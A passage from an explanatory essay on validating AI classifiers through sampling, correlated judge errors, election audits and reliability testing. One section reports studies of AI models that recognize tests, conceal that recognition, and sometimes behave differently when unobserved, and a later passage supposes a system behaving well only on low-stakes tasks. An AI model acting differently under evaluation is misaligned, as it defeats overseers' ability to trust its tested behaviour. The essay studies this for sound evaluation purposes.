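The senior lawyers could see both the contract lawyers' decisions and GPT-4's output when they labelled the documents. The paper defends this as the way senior lawyers normally work, since they have the final say. But seeing GPT-4's output could have biased their labels. They labelled 90 documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had marked as relevant, and sided with GPT-4 on 38. Each of the 38 stands for about 610 documents, so together they account for over 40% of the estimated relevant documents. If GPT-4's output had swayed the senior lawyers on half of the 38, the contract lawyers' recall would be about 70% rather than 55%, and GPT-4's precision would be about 47%. The contract lawyers' decisions could also have swayed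 them, which would bias the estimates the other way.

All 11 authors list an affiliation with Relativity or the firm Redgrave Data, and the study was part of the development of a commercial product. Three of them also co-wrote the article by Ahmadia and colleagues, which reports that people missed about half of the relevant documents the AI had found. The published counts imply about 45%. Omrani and colleagues caution that first-level review doesn't always have such low recall, and that later quality checks in the lawsuit may have caught many of the misses.

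The 2026 Redgrave study supports the same conclusion. Its conventional review, by a team of 24 people with a continuously trained classifier, had 64% recall. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that Relativity's language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection of 45,004 documents. Keeling's *Results Are In*, published on Relativity's own blog, says the law firm deliberately chose a difficult collection.

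These figures come from high-volume first-level review. The senior lawyers who label a validation sample read fewer documents and know the case better, so they probably miss less. But usually no one independently checks their labels, so we don't know how much less they miss.

### Blind review and second looks

In the end-of-review procedure described earlier, the senior lawyers first label the sample blind, because a labeller who knows that the classifier discarded a document may expect it to be irrelevant and repeat the classifier's mistake.

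The second look at disagreements, called adjudication, corrects only some of the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the hasty reviewer labels 1,800 documents that the classifier discarded, 40 of which are relevant. The reviewer flags 32 of the 40 and wrongly flags 35 others. A perfect adjudicator would reject the 35 false alarms and keep the 32 real misses, raising estimated recall from 70% to 83%. This is still too high, because nobody reconsiders the eight relevant documents that both the classifier and the reviewer rejected.

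A less careful adjudicator might defer to the machine and also drop half of the 32 real misses, which would raise estimated recall to 91%. A persuasive explanation from the machine makes this more likely. Language-model tools often explain each decision, and Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect how the model decided and may make reviewers rely on it too much. A log of changed labels shows how many documents the adjudicator reconsidered, but someone has to reread those documents to find out which changes were right. The team should at least report recall before and after the second look.

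It is better to mix the 67 conflicts with a random sample of documents on which the reviewer and the classifier agreed, and give them all to a lawyer who has seen neither decision. If the lawyer reads 400 of the 1,733 agreed documents, about two of the eight shared misses will be among them. That is too few for a precise estimate, but finding them would show that the problem exists.

Blind review prevents the labeller from copying the classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't remove other shared causes of error. The text-only reviewer will still miss most of the scanned forms, even without knowing the classifier's decisions. The remedy is to give the labeller better information than the classifier had, in this case the page images. For language-model reviews, Ahmadia and colleagues pass on the advice that the person who writes the prompt should not label the documents that test it. If one lawyer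 did both and misread the legal request, the mistake would affect both the classifier and the labels.

### AI judges

Lawyers are expensive, so people may want to use a language model to label the sample instead. A model that evaluates another system's output is called an AI judge. Even if the judge is accurate and comes from a different company than the classifier, it may make some of the same mistakes.

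Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For pairs of models, they measured how often both had picked the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This avoids counting two models as similar just because both are usually right.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
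|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for these factors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

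Models may agree on an answer marked wrong because it is tempting enough to fool people too, or because the answer key is mistaken. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows a question about how a court would rule on a law about signatures for election candidates. None of the 71 models gave the official answer, and five of the six whose answers appear on the page chose the same other answer. The models may share a misunderstanding of the law, or the official answer may be wrong.

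In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated. This correlation also depends on the quality of the reference labels, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the answer key. The resulting error in another model's score is

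judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong).

A model weaker than the judge is rarely right when the judge is wrong, so the judge usually overestimates the model's accuracy. A stronger model loses credit for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong, so its accuracy usually looks too low. The overestimate was especially large for some models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers.

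The problem is more severe in document review because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the judge and the classifier agree whenever they are both wrong about a document. The severity therefore depends on how often they are wrong about the same documents. Two studies from 2026 measured this kind of overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the effective sample size formula for clusters, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0%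 of the time and the best single model 71.8%. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. But the effective number of votes was about as low on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models that were right 66% of the time. On a second dataset, where the three large models averaged 71%, the correlation was 0.60. Bad reference labels don't seem to explain the pattern. When the researchers reversed up to 10% of the labels for a panel of small models, the correlation rose only from 0.21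 to 0.23.

### What agreement between two judges shows

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 8% of the time, about the error rate of those three large models. If p is the error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors, both judges are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Judges agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
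| 0 | 0.6% | 85.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.56 | 4.8% | 93.5% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 100% | 8.0% |

If the judges' errors were independent, agreement would cut the risk of a wrong answer from 8% to 0.8%. With a correlation of 0.56, it cuts the risk only to 5.1%. Judges also agree more often when their errors are correlated, so a high agreement rate may be a sign of shared mistakes.

You can't tell how accurate two judges are from their agreement rate alone. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For judges who agree 93.5% of the time, that minimum is about 3.2%. The agreement rate gives no useful upper limit, because two judges who make all the same mistakes always agree, however inaccurate they are.

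An AI judge with the text-only reviewer's blind spot would agree with the classifier on 97.5% of the 200,000 documents. The correlation between its errors and the classifier's would be about 0.6, similar to what Hossain and colleagues measured between large models on other tasks. The comparison would fail to reveal 3,000 of the 4,000 documents the classifier missed, yet a report of 97.5% agreement with an independent AI judge would sound reassuring.

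Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated among large models from different companies as among three Gemini models from Google. Between large and small models, the average correlation was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six large ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate models reached 93.3% on their own, so greater independence doesn't always make up for lower accuracy.

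Disagreements between judges are still useful because each one points to an error that a person can look for. But a person also has to check a random sample of the documents on which the judges agree, because those documents contain all the shared errors.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the labeller's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let s be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of relevant documents that the labeller recognizes, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of irrelevant documents that the labeller wrongly flags. If the true elusion is e, the labeller will report an elusion of

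a = s × e + f × (1 − e).

Solving for e gives

e = (a − f) ÷ (s − f).

The hasty reviewer reports 6,720 misses among 180,000 documents, so a is 3.73%. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.02, the formula gives 1.73% ÷ 0.78, or 2.2%. That is 4,000 misses and a recall of 80%, which is correct.

*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job site Indeed estimated the share of certain poor job recommendations that it could fix with information its system could already represent. A language model classified about 4,000 records, which gave a share of 56.4%. People checked about 100 records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a false-alarm rate of 22.2%. Correcting for these error rates raised the share to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. The interval is wide because 100 records give only rough estimates of the model's error rates.

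The correction is even more fragile when the target is rare, because it subtracts the false-alarm rate from a number only slightly larger. If the hasty reviewer's false-alarm rate is really 2% but the team assumes a different figure, the corrected estimate can be far off.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected number of misses | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6,200 | 72% |
| 2% (correct) | 4,000 | 80% |
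| 3% | about 1,700 | 90% |
| 4% | less than zero | over 100% |

Suppose the team tests the reviewer on 100 relevant and 500 irrelevant documents to estimate the reviewer's error rates, and has the reviewer label 1,800 discarded documents. By the variance formula that Indeed gives, the standard error of recall is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a perfect labeller. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

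The error rates must also hold in the population to which the team applies them, here the discard set. The text-only reviewer recognizes all 16,000 relevant documents that the classifier found and 1,000 of the 4,000 that it missed, or 85% overall. A team that tested this reviewer on a random sample of relevant documents would use a sensitivity of 85%, correct the 1,000 reported misses to about 1,180, and still estimate recall at 93%. If it tested the reviewer only on documents that the classifier had found, it would measure a sensitivity of 100% and make no correction. The team should use 25%, the reviewer's sensitivity among the documents that the classifier missed.

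To measure that figure, the team needs relevant documents that the classifier missed, with labels more reliable than the reviewer's. If better-informed experts look for these documents in a random sample of the discard set, their labels are enough to estimate elusion without the Rogan–Gladen formula. The reviewer's labels can then make that estimate more precise, as in methods that correct machine labels with a trusted sample. But if the experts also work from the extracted text, they will miss the same forms, and the corrected estimate of recall will still be too high.

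## Samples that are not random and outputs that depend on being checked

Even with perfect labels, a sample gives a biased estimate of the error rate if reviewers are more or less likely to check wrong decisions than correct ones. Correlation among the errors does not cause this bias in a simple random sample.

### Meng's identity

Suppose reviewers check 20,000 of the 200,000 documents in the running example, chosen for convenience. The classifier made 8,000 errors, a true error rate of 4%, so a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 800. The convenience sample contains only 565, which gives an apparent error rate of 2.8%.

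Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this gap. As before, Iᵢ is 1 if item i is in the sample and eᵢ is 1 if the decision on it is wrong. Let f be the share of items checked, σ the standard deviation of the eᵢ, and ρ the correlation between Iᵢ and eᵢ over the whole population (not the intraclass correlation, which has the same symbol). Then

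apparent error rate − true error rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The proof writes the covariance of Iᵢ and eᵢ in two ways, with ê as the apparent rate and p as the true rate. First, the covariance is the average of Iᵢeᵢ minus the product of the two averages. The average of Iᵢeᵢ is f × ê, the share of all items that are both checked and wrong, and the product of the averages is f × p, so the covariance is f × ê − f × p. Second, the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for the Iᵢ and σ for the eᵢ. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the formula.

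In the example, f is 0.1, so the middle factor is √9 = 3, and σ is √(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.196. With ρ = −0.02, the gap is

−0.02 × 3 × 0.196 = −0.0118,

which lowers the apparent rate from 4% to 2.8%. A correlation of −0.02 sounds negligible, but it means that reviewers checked 10.1% of the correct decisions and only 7.1% of the wrong ones. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√(N − 1) in size, or 0.002 here.

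To see how much the convenient sample is worth, we can ask how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error. The answer is close to

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (1/9) × 2,500 ≈ 280.

The 20,000 checks are therefore about as good as 280 random ones. But a reviewer who applied the usual formula would report an interval of 2.6% to 3.0%, which is narrow and wrong. Checking more documents in the same way would narrow it further. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

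Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400.

The gap is ρ√(N − 1) times the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size. This multiple is about 9 in the running example, and it would be 28 in a collection ten times as large with the same ρ. Meng calls this growth with population size the law of large populations. But ρ also depends on how much of the collection the reviewers check. If they are always 30% less likely to check a wrong decision than a correct one, the apparent rate is 2.8% however many documents they check, but ρ is −0.02 when they check a tenth of the collection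 and −0.006 when they check a hundredth. So a small ρ doesn't mean the gap is small when the sample is a small part of the population.

Reviewers can't estimate ρ from the convenience sample, because it contains no unchecked documents to compare with. It measures errors only in the documents it covers, so reviewers also need a random sample of the rest. If they drew 1,000 of the 180,000 unchecked documents at random, they would find about 41 errors. Scaling these up to all 180,000 and adding the 565 known errors gives an overall error rate of about 4%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

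### How errors come to be over- or under-checked

Reviewers often avoid difficult items. Suppose that in the concentrated version of the running example they skip the 4,000 scanned forms, which are slow to open, and draw 20,000 documents at random from the other 196,000. The skipped forms are only 2% of the collection but contain half of the errors, so the apparent error rate is 2.0%. If the forms had an average error rate, as they might in the scattered version, skipping them would not bias the estimate. Errors with a shared cause therefore do bias a sample if the same cause keeps people from checking the affected items.

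Checks prompted by complaints usually overrepresent the errors people can see and leave out the others. In a lawsuit, a log of the other side's complaints would contain many false alarms and hardly any misses, because that side never sees the discarded documents.

Many organizations let a model choose what to check. Insurers may investigate the claims that a model flags as suspicious, and the US tax authority uses a model to select returns for audit. In *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, Cook (2016) simulated how this affects a classifier's AUC, the measure of ranking ability used above for X-rays. The classifier's true AUC was 0.83. When the test included only the half of the items that the classifier had scored highest, its measured AUC averaged 0.72, because dropping the low-scoring half removed the pairs of items that were easiest to tell apart. When an unrelated but accurate model chose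 the items, the measured AUC averaged 0.94. Cook's proposed correction, which assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, removed the bias in the first case and most of it in the second. A random sample would not have needed the correction.

A public benchmark is a more extreme case, because none of the real work can enter the sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much the choice of test items matters. They drew a uniform random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply in each, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. OpenAI's usual tests instead use prompts selected because they had caused failures before. For comparable types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random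 sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts.

For the newest model in the study, predictions from the random sample were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the recent traffic.

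### Tuning on the test sample

A random sample can also become biased later, if the team uses it to improve the classifier. Suppose a sample of 1,500 documents contains 60 errors, and the team corrects them. The sample now has no errors, but the collection still has 7,940, because the team corrected only the decisions in the sample.

When a team picks the prompt that scores best on a sample, that score tends to overstate the prompt's recall. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on a sample containing 100 relevant documents and keeps the one that finds the most. If every prompt has a true recall of 80% and their results are independent, the best one will appear to have a recall of about 87%. In practice the prompts will tend to miss the same documents, so their scores will vary less from one another and the bias will be smaller. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the winner will appear to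 have a recall of about 85%.

The remedy is to fix all the outputs before drawing the sample, as the proof for random samples requires:

1. Finish tuning, run the classifier on the whole population, and store every decision.
2. Make later changes detectable, for example by giving a copy of the decisions to the other side.
3. Draw the sample by a method that nobody could have predicted.
4. Label the sampled items and compare the labels with the stored decisions.

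The reviewer should not rerun the classifier on the sampled items, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. A team that changes the classifier after seeing the results has to start again from the first step.

### Election audits as a model

Some election officials already follow this procedure, under conditions where someone may be trying to cheat. A risk-limiting audit checks by hand whether the vote-counting machines found the right winner. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost, whatever caused the error.

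In the simplest version, officials need to know only who is supposed to have won and by how much. Suppose a candidate reportedly received 60% of the valid votes. The audit starts with a score of 1. A ballot for the candidate multiplies the score by 1.18, and a valid ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. If the candidate really received half of the votes or fewer, the average multiplier is at most

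0.5 × 1.18 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 1.

The score works like the bet in adaptive auditing, so if the reported result is wrong, it has only about a 10% chance of ever reaching 9.9, the level at which the audit stops and confirms the result. If the score falls below 0.011, officials count all the ballots. An audit takes about 120 ballots on average when the winner truly has 60% of the vote, but 3,860 when the share is 52%. The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many must be checked. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

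A comparison audit is closer to validating a classifier, because officials compare the machine's reading of each sampled ballot with their own. Merced County in California held one after its November 2011 election for mayor. Its official system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student wrote software that read digital images of all 7,120 and found the same winner, by 192 votes. Before the audit began, the organizers posted the software's reading of every ballot on a website so that anyone could check that the readings didn't change later. Four people then supplied two digits each to start a public random-number program, which selected 198 ballots, and the software's reading of every one matched the human reading.

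A sample of 198 ballots was enough to meet the audit's risk limit of 10%. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, for instance when a vote for the runner-up is counted for the winner, so a false lead of 192 votes would require at least 96 misread ballots. If 96 of the 7,120 ballots had been misread, the chance that 198 random draws would miss all of them is about 7%.

This calculation is the same whether the 96 ballots have unrelated faults, all come from one broken scanner, or were altered by a hacker. A hacker who knew which ballots officials would examine could leave those alone and change others, but if the readings are fixed before an unpredictable draw, the hacker can only guess which ballots those will be. The guarantee therefore holds even when someone has coordinated the errors on purpose, which makes them as correlated as errors can be.

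The guarantee depends on the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. Officials must also agree in advance on how to read unclear marks. For a classifier, the equivalent of the paper record is the original documents and labels that don't share the classifier's mistakes. The two sides in a lawsuit could easily copy the rest of the procedure by storing the classifier's decisions and each supplying some of the digits for the draw.

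### AI systems that recognize tests

A hacker has to predict which ballots officials will check. An AI model may have an easier task if it is checked with a separate test, because the test may look different from real work. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real work evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published experiments on whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. The researchers added or removed passages about being tested in the model's written reasoning. This changed how often models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026).

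Later studies found that models often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Williams and colleagues found a larger difference, with GPT-5.2 classifying at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

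More realistic tests are harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a coding assistant that the UK AI Security Institute built. When the simulated tasks were copied from ordinary work, the best model could pick out the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models were better at spotting the simulation when the scenario gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Such situations are rare in real use, so a model has reason to suspect a test even if every detail is realistic. Telling a model that it is talking to real users helps only a little. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told this still put the probability that they were in a test at 15% to 55%.

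A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite the institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried reliably predicted the symbol from the model's internal activity.

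How much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the paper found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on it were separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue a safety assessment because the model seemed to recognize the tests. That was reasonable, since good behaviour in a recognized test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, even if recognition often has only a small effect.

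### Sampling completed work

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1% on documents it identifies as part of a test and 4% on all others. If a team gives it a separate test of 20,000 documents and it identifies them as a test, the team will measure an error rate of about 1%, with a very small margin of error, and a larger test would give the same result. Each document has two possible outcomes, depending on whether the classifier identifies it as part of a test, and the team sees only the outcome when it does.

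If the classifier instead works through the 200,000 real documents, and the team draws a sample only after storing the decisions, it will find an error rate of about 4%. The sample measures the collection's true error rate without bias because the classifier made every decision before anyone knew which ones would be sampled. The classifier may have predicted a check and worked more carefully throughout, or predicted that reviewers would look at the first thousand documents and worked carefully only on those. Either behaviour would affect the true error rate, but the sample would still measure it without bias. The estimate applies only to the completed work, and the model may behave differently on later tasks where more is at stake.

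A separate test can still work if the model can't distinguish it from real use. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, comes close. GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in the replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones and far below those in traditional tests.

Such tests remain necessary when mistakes take effect before anyone can check a sample. A legal team can hold back its documents until it has checked the classifier's decisions, but an AI system that sends payments acts immediately, so sampling its completed work can catch a bad payment only after the money has gone.

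## Arguments from an AI system's track record

Suppose a company has used an AI system for a year to approve suppliers' invoices. People checked all 10,000 approvals and found no mistakes, and the company now wants the system to pay invoices without review. Nobody can draw a sample of next year's invoices, so the company has to argue from past performance. This track-record argument has five premises:

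1. People measured the past results correctly.
2. The system hasn't changed.
3. Future cases resemble past ones in every respect that affects the chance of an error.
4. The record contains enough separate chances to fail.
5. The system behaves the same way when more is at stake.

If all five hold, a clean record is strong evidence. But any one of them can be false while the record still looks perfect.

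Measurement can go wrong in the ways already described, such as when labels share the system's mistakes. Errors are especially likely to be missed in long records because companies rarely check all past work. "No known errors" often means only that nobody complained, and a supplier who is paid twice, for example, may not mention it.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability is a precise version of the premise that future cases resemble past ones. A series of outcomes is exchangeable if every ordering of the same results is equally probable. For example, if exactly one of three decisions is an error, it must be equally likely to be the first, second or third.

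Errors can be exchangeable without being independent. In the earlier example of a vendor with two layouts, the software misread either all 600 of a quarter's invoices or none. Those 600 outcomes are perfectly correlated, but they are exchangeable because reordering them doesn't change their joint probability.

If past and future decisions are exchangeable, a long clean record is reassuring even when errors are correlated. If exactly one of 10,001 decisions is wrong, the error is equally likely to be in any position. The probability that the system gets the first 10,000 right and the next one wrong is therefore at most 1 in 10,001.

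A random sample guarantees that the checked and unchecked items in a population are exchangeable, because chance alone decides which items are checked. A sample of this year's invoices can't include next year's, so applying the results to next year's invoices requires assuming that they are exchangeable with this year's. A larger sample of this year's invoices doesn't make that assumption any safer.

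The assumption can fail badly even if the classifier stays the same. In the concentrated version of the running example, the classifier got every scanned form wrong and about 2% of everything else. Its overall error rate was only 4% because few of the documents were scans. If scanned forms make up 30% of the next collection and the classifier gets them all wrong, its overall error rate will be about 31%. A reviewer who had measured the two error rates separately could have predicted this by weighting them for the new mix of documents. But this only works for kinds of document that were in the old collection and that the reviewer thought to measure separately.

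Changing the system also breaks exchangeability, because the old and new decisions come from different systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses this for bug fixes. A fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. They see a long run of the repaired program without a failure as the only way to gain confidence in the fix. AI systems change often, since a supplier may update the model and the company may edit the prompt or connect new tools.

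### How many chances to fail

Suppose the 10,000 invoices came from 50 suppliers, 200 from each, and each supplier used its own layout. Suppose also that the system either reads a layout correctly or misreads every invoice that uses it. The record then contains only 50 separate chances to fail, one for each layout, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50, or about 6%, on the share of layouts that the system misreads. If all 10,000 invoices had been separate chances to fail, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

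The record is compatible with the system misreading the layouts of about six of the next 100 suppliers. At 200 invoices each, that would be 1,200 errors. The record is much more reassuring for the 50 existing suppliers, because the system has read each of their layouts correctly 200 times and will probably keep doing so until a supplier changes its layout.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. If the errors within a supplier's invoices had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would make the 10,000 decisions equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the upper bound would be roughly 0.6%. But how strongly errors cluster can't be estimated from a record with no errors, so someone who understands how the system works has to judge how many independent chances to fail it had.

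A track record may include only one test for some causes of failure. If tax rules stayed the same all year, the system made all 10,000 decisions under a single set of rules, so they are weak evidence about how it will handle next year's changes.

### A kind of case that has not come up

Now suppose that none of the 10,000 invoices was in a foreign currency. The company considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the system handles every invoice correctly. Under the second, it has a blind spot and gets half of all foreign-currency invoices wrong, but handles the rest correctly. Bayes' theorem says how the record should change the odds between them:

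odds of a blind spot after the record = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if there is a blind spot, divided by its probability if there isn't. Both hypotheses give every domestic invoice the same chance of a correct decision, so each one contributes a factor of 1. Each correctly handled foreign invoice contributes a factor of ½. With k foreign invoices in a clean record, the likelihood ratio is

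1¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ × (½)ᵏ = (½)ᵏ.

With no foreign invoices, k is zero and the ratio is 1. If the company put the probability of a blind spot at 10% before the first invoice, it should still put it at 10% after 10,000 domestic invoices. Five foreign invoices, all handled correctly, would reduce the probability to about 0.35%.

A track record can still be evidence about new kinds of case. Suppose the company also considers a third hypothesis, that careless developers built a system that is unreliable on everything. The company starts with probabilities of 50% for a sound system, 40% for a careless one and 10% for a blind spot. A long clean record practically rules out carelessness, and the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 83% and 17%. The chance of trouble with foreign invoices has then fallen from 50% to 17%, but it will stay at 17% however many more domestic invoices the system handles.

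Companies sensibly give a new system small tasks first, so its track record often includes no cases like the high-stakes ones. A $2 million invoice may come with a longer contract and stranger terms than a $200 one, so a system may do worse on it simply because it is harder. The system can also read the amount, and just as some models recognize tests, it might recognize that more is at stake and behave differently. Its record on small tasks would not reveal this, in the same way that a swindler who repays ten small loans on time has the same record as an honest borrower until he absconds with a large one.

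### Failure-free testing of critical software

Aviation engineers faced these problems long before modern AI. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

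They ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and every value of λ is equally plausible at the start. After the test, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

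where the integral runs over all positive values of λ. For t = t₀ this is ½. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 91% chance of lasting another 100, and only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Someone with strong reasons to trust a program needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which people want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Before testing starts, they essentially have to believe already that the program is that reliable.

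*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, reached a similar conclusion. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take over a million years on average with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing each bug as it appears improves the software, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated similar data for six programs and estimated that finding the last bug before the programs reached the required reliability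 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But the real rate might be one in ten million hours, more than 300 times as high. Butler and Finelli point out that a 100-year test would most likely contain no joint failures in either case, so it couldn't show that the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. This is partly because some inputs are hard for every version, just as some questions are hard for every AI judge.

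A developer may also point to its record with earlier products. If its last n systems all turned out to be reliable, and each new one has the same unknown chance of success, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next will also be reliable as

(n + 1)/(n + 2),

for someone who starts with no opinion. Five successes out of five give 6/7, or 86%. They consider even this optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

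These results are discouraging mainly because the required failure rates are so low. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure would support that figure. For an office task where one error in 1,000 is acceptable, about 3,000 failure-free cases would be enough. Testing can therefore provide good evidence of moderate reliability if the test cases are representative of later use.

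### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

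| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

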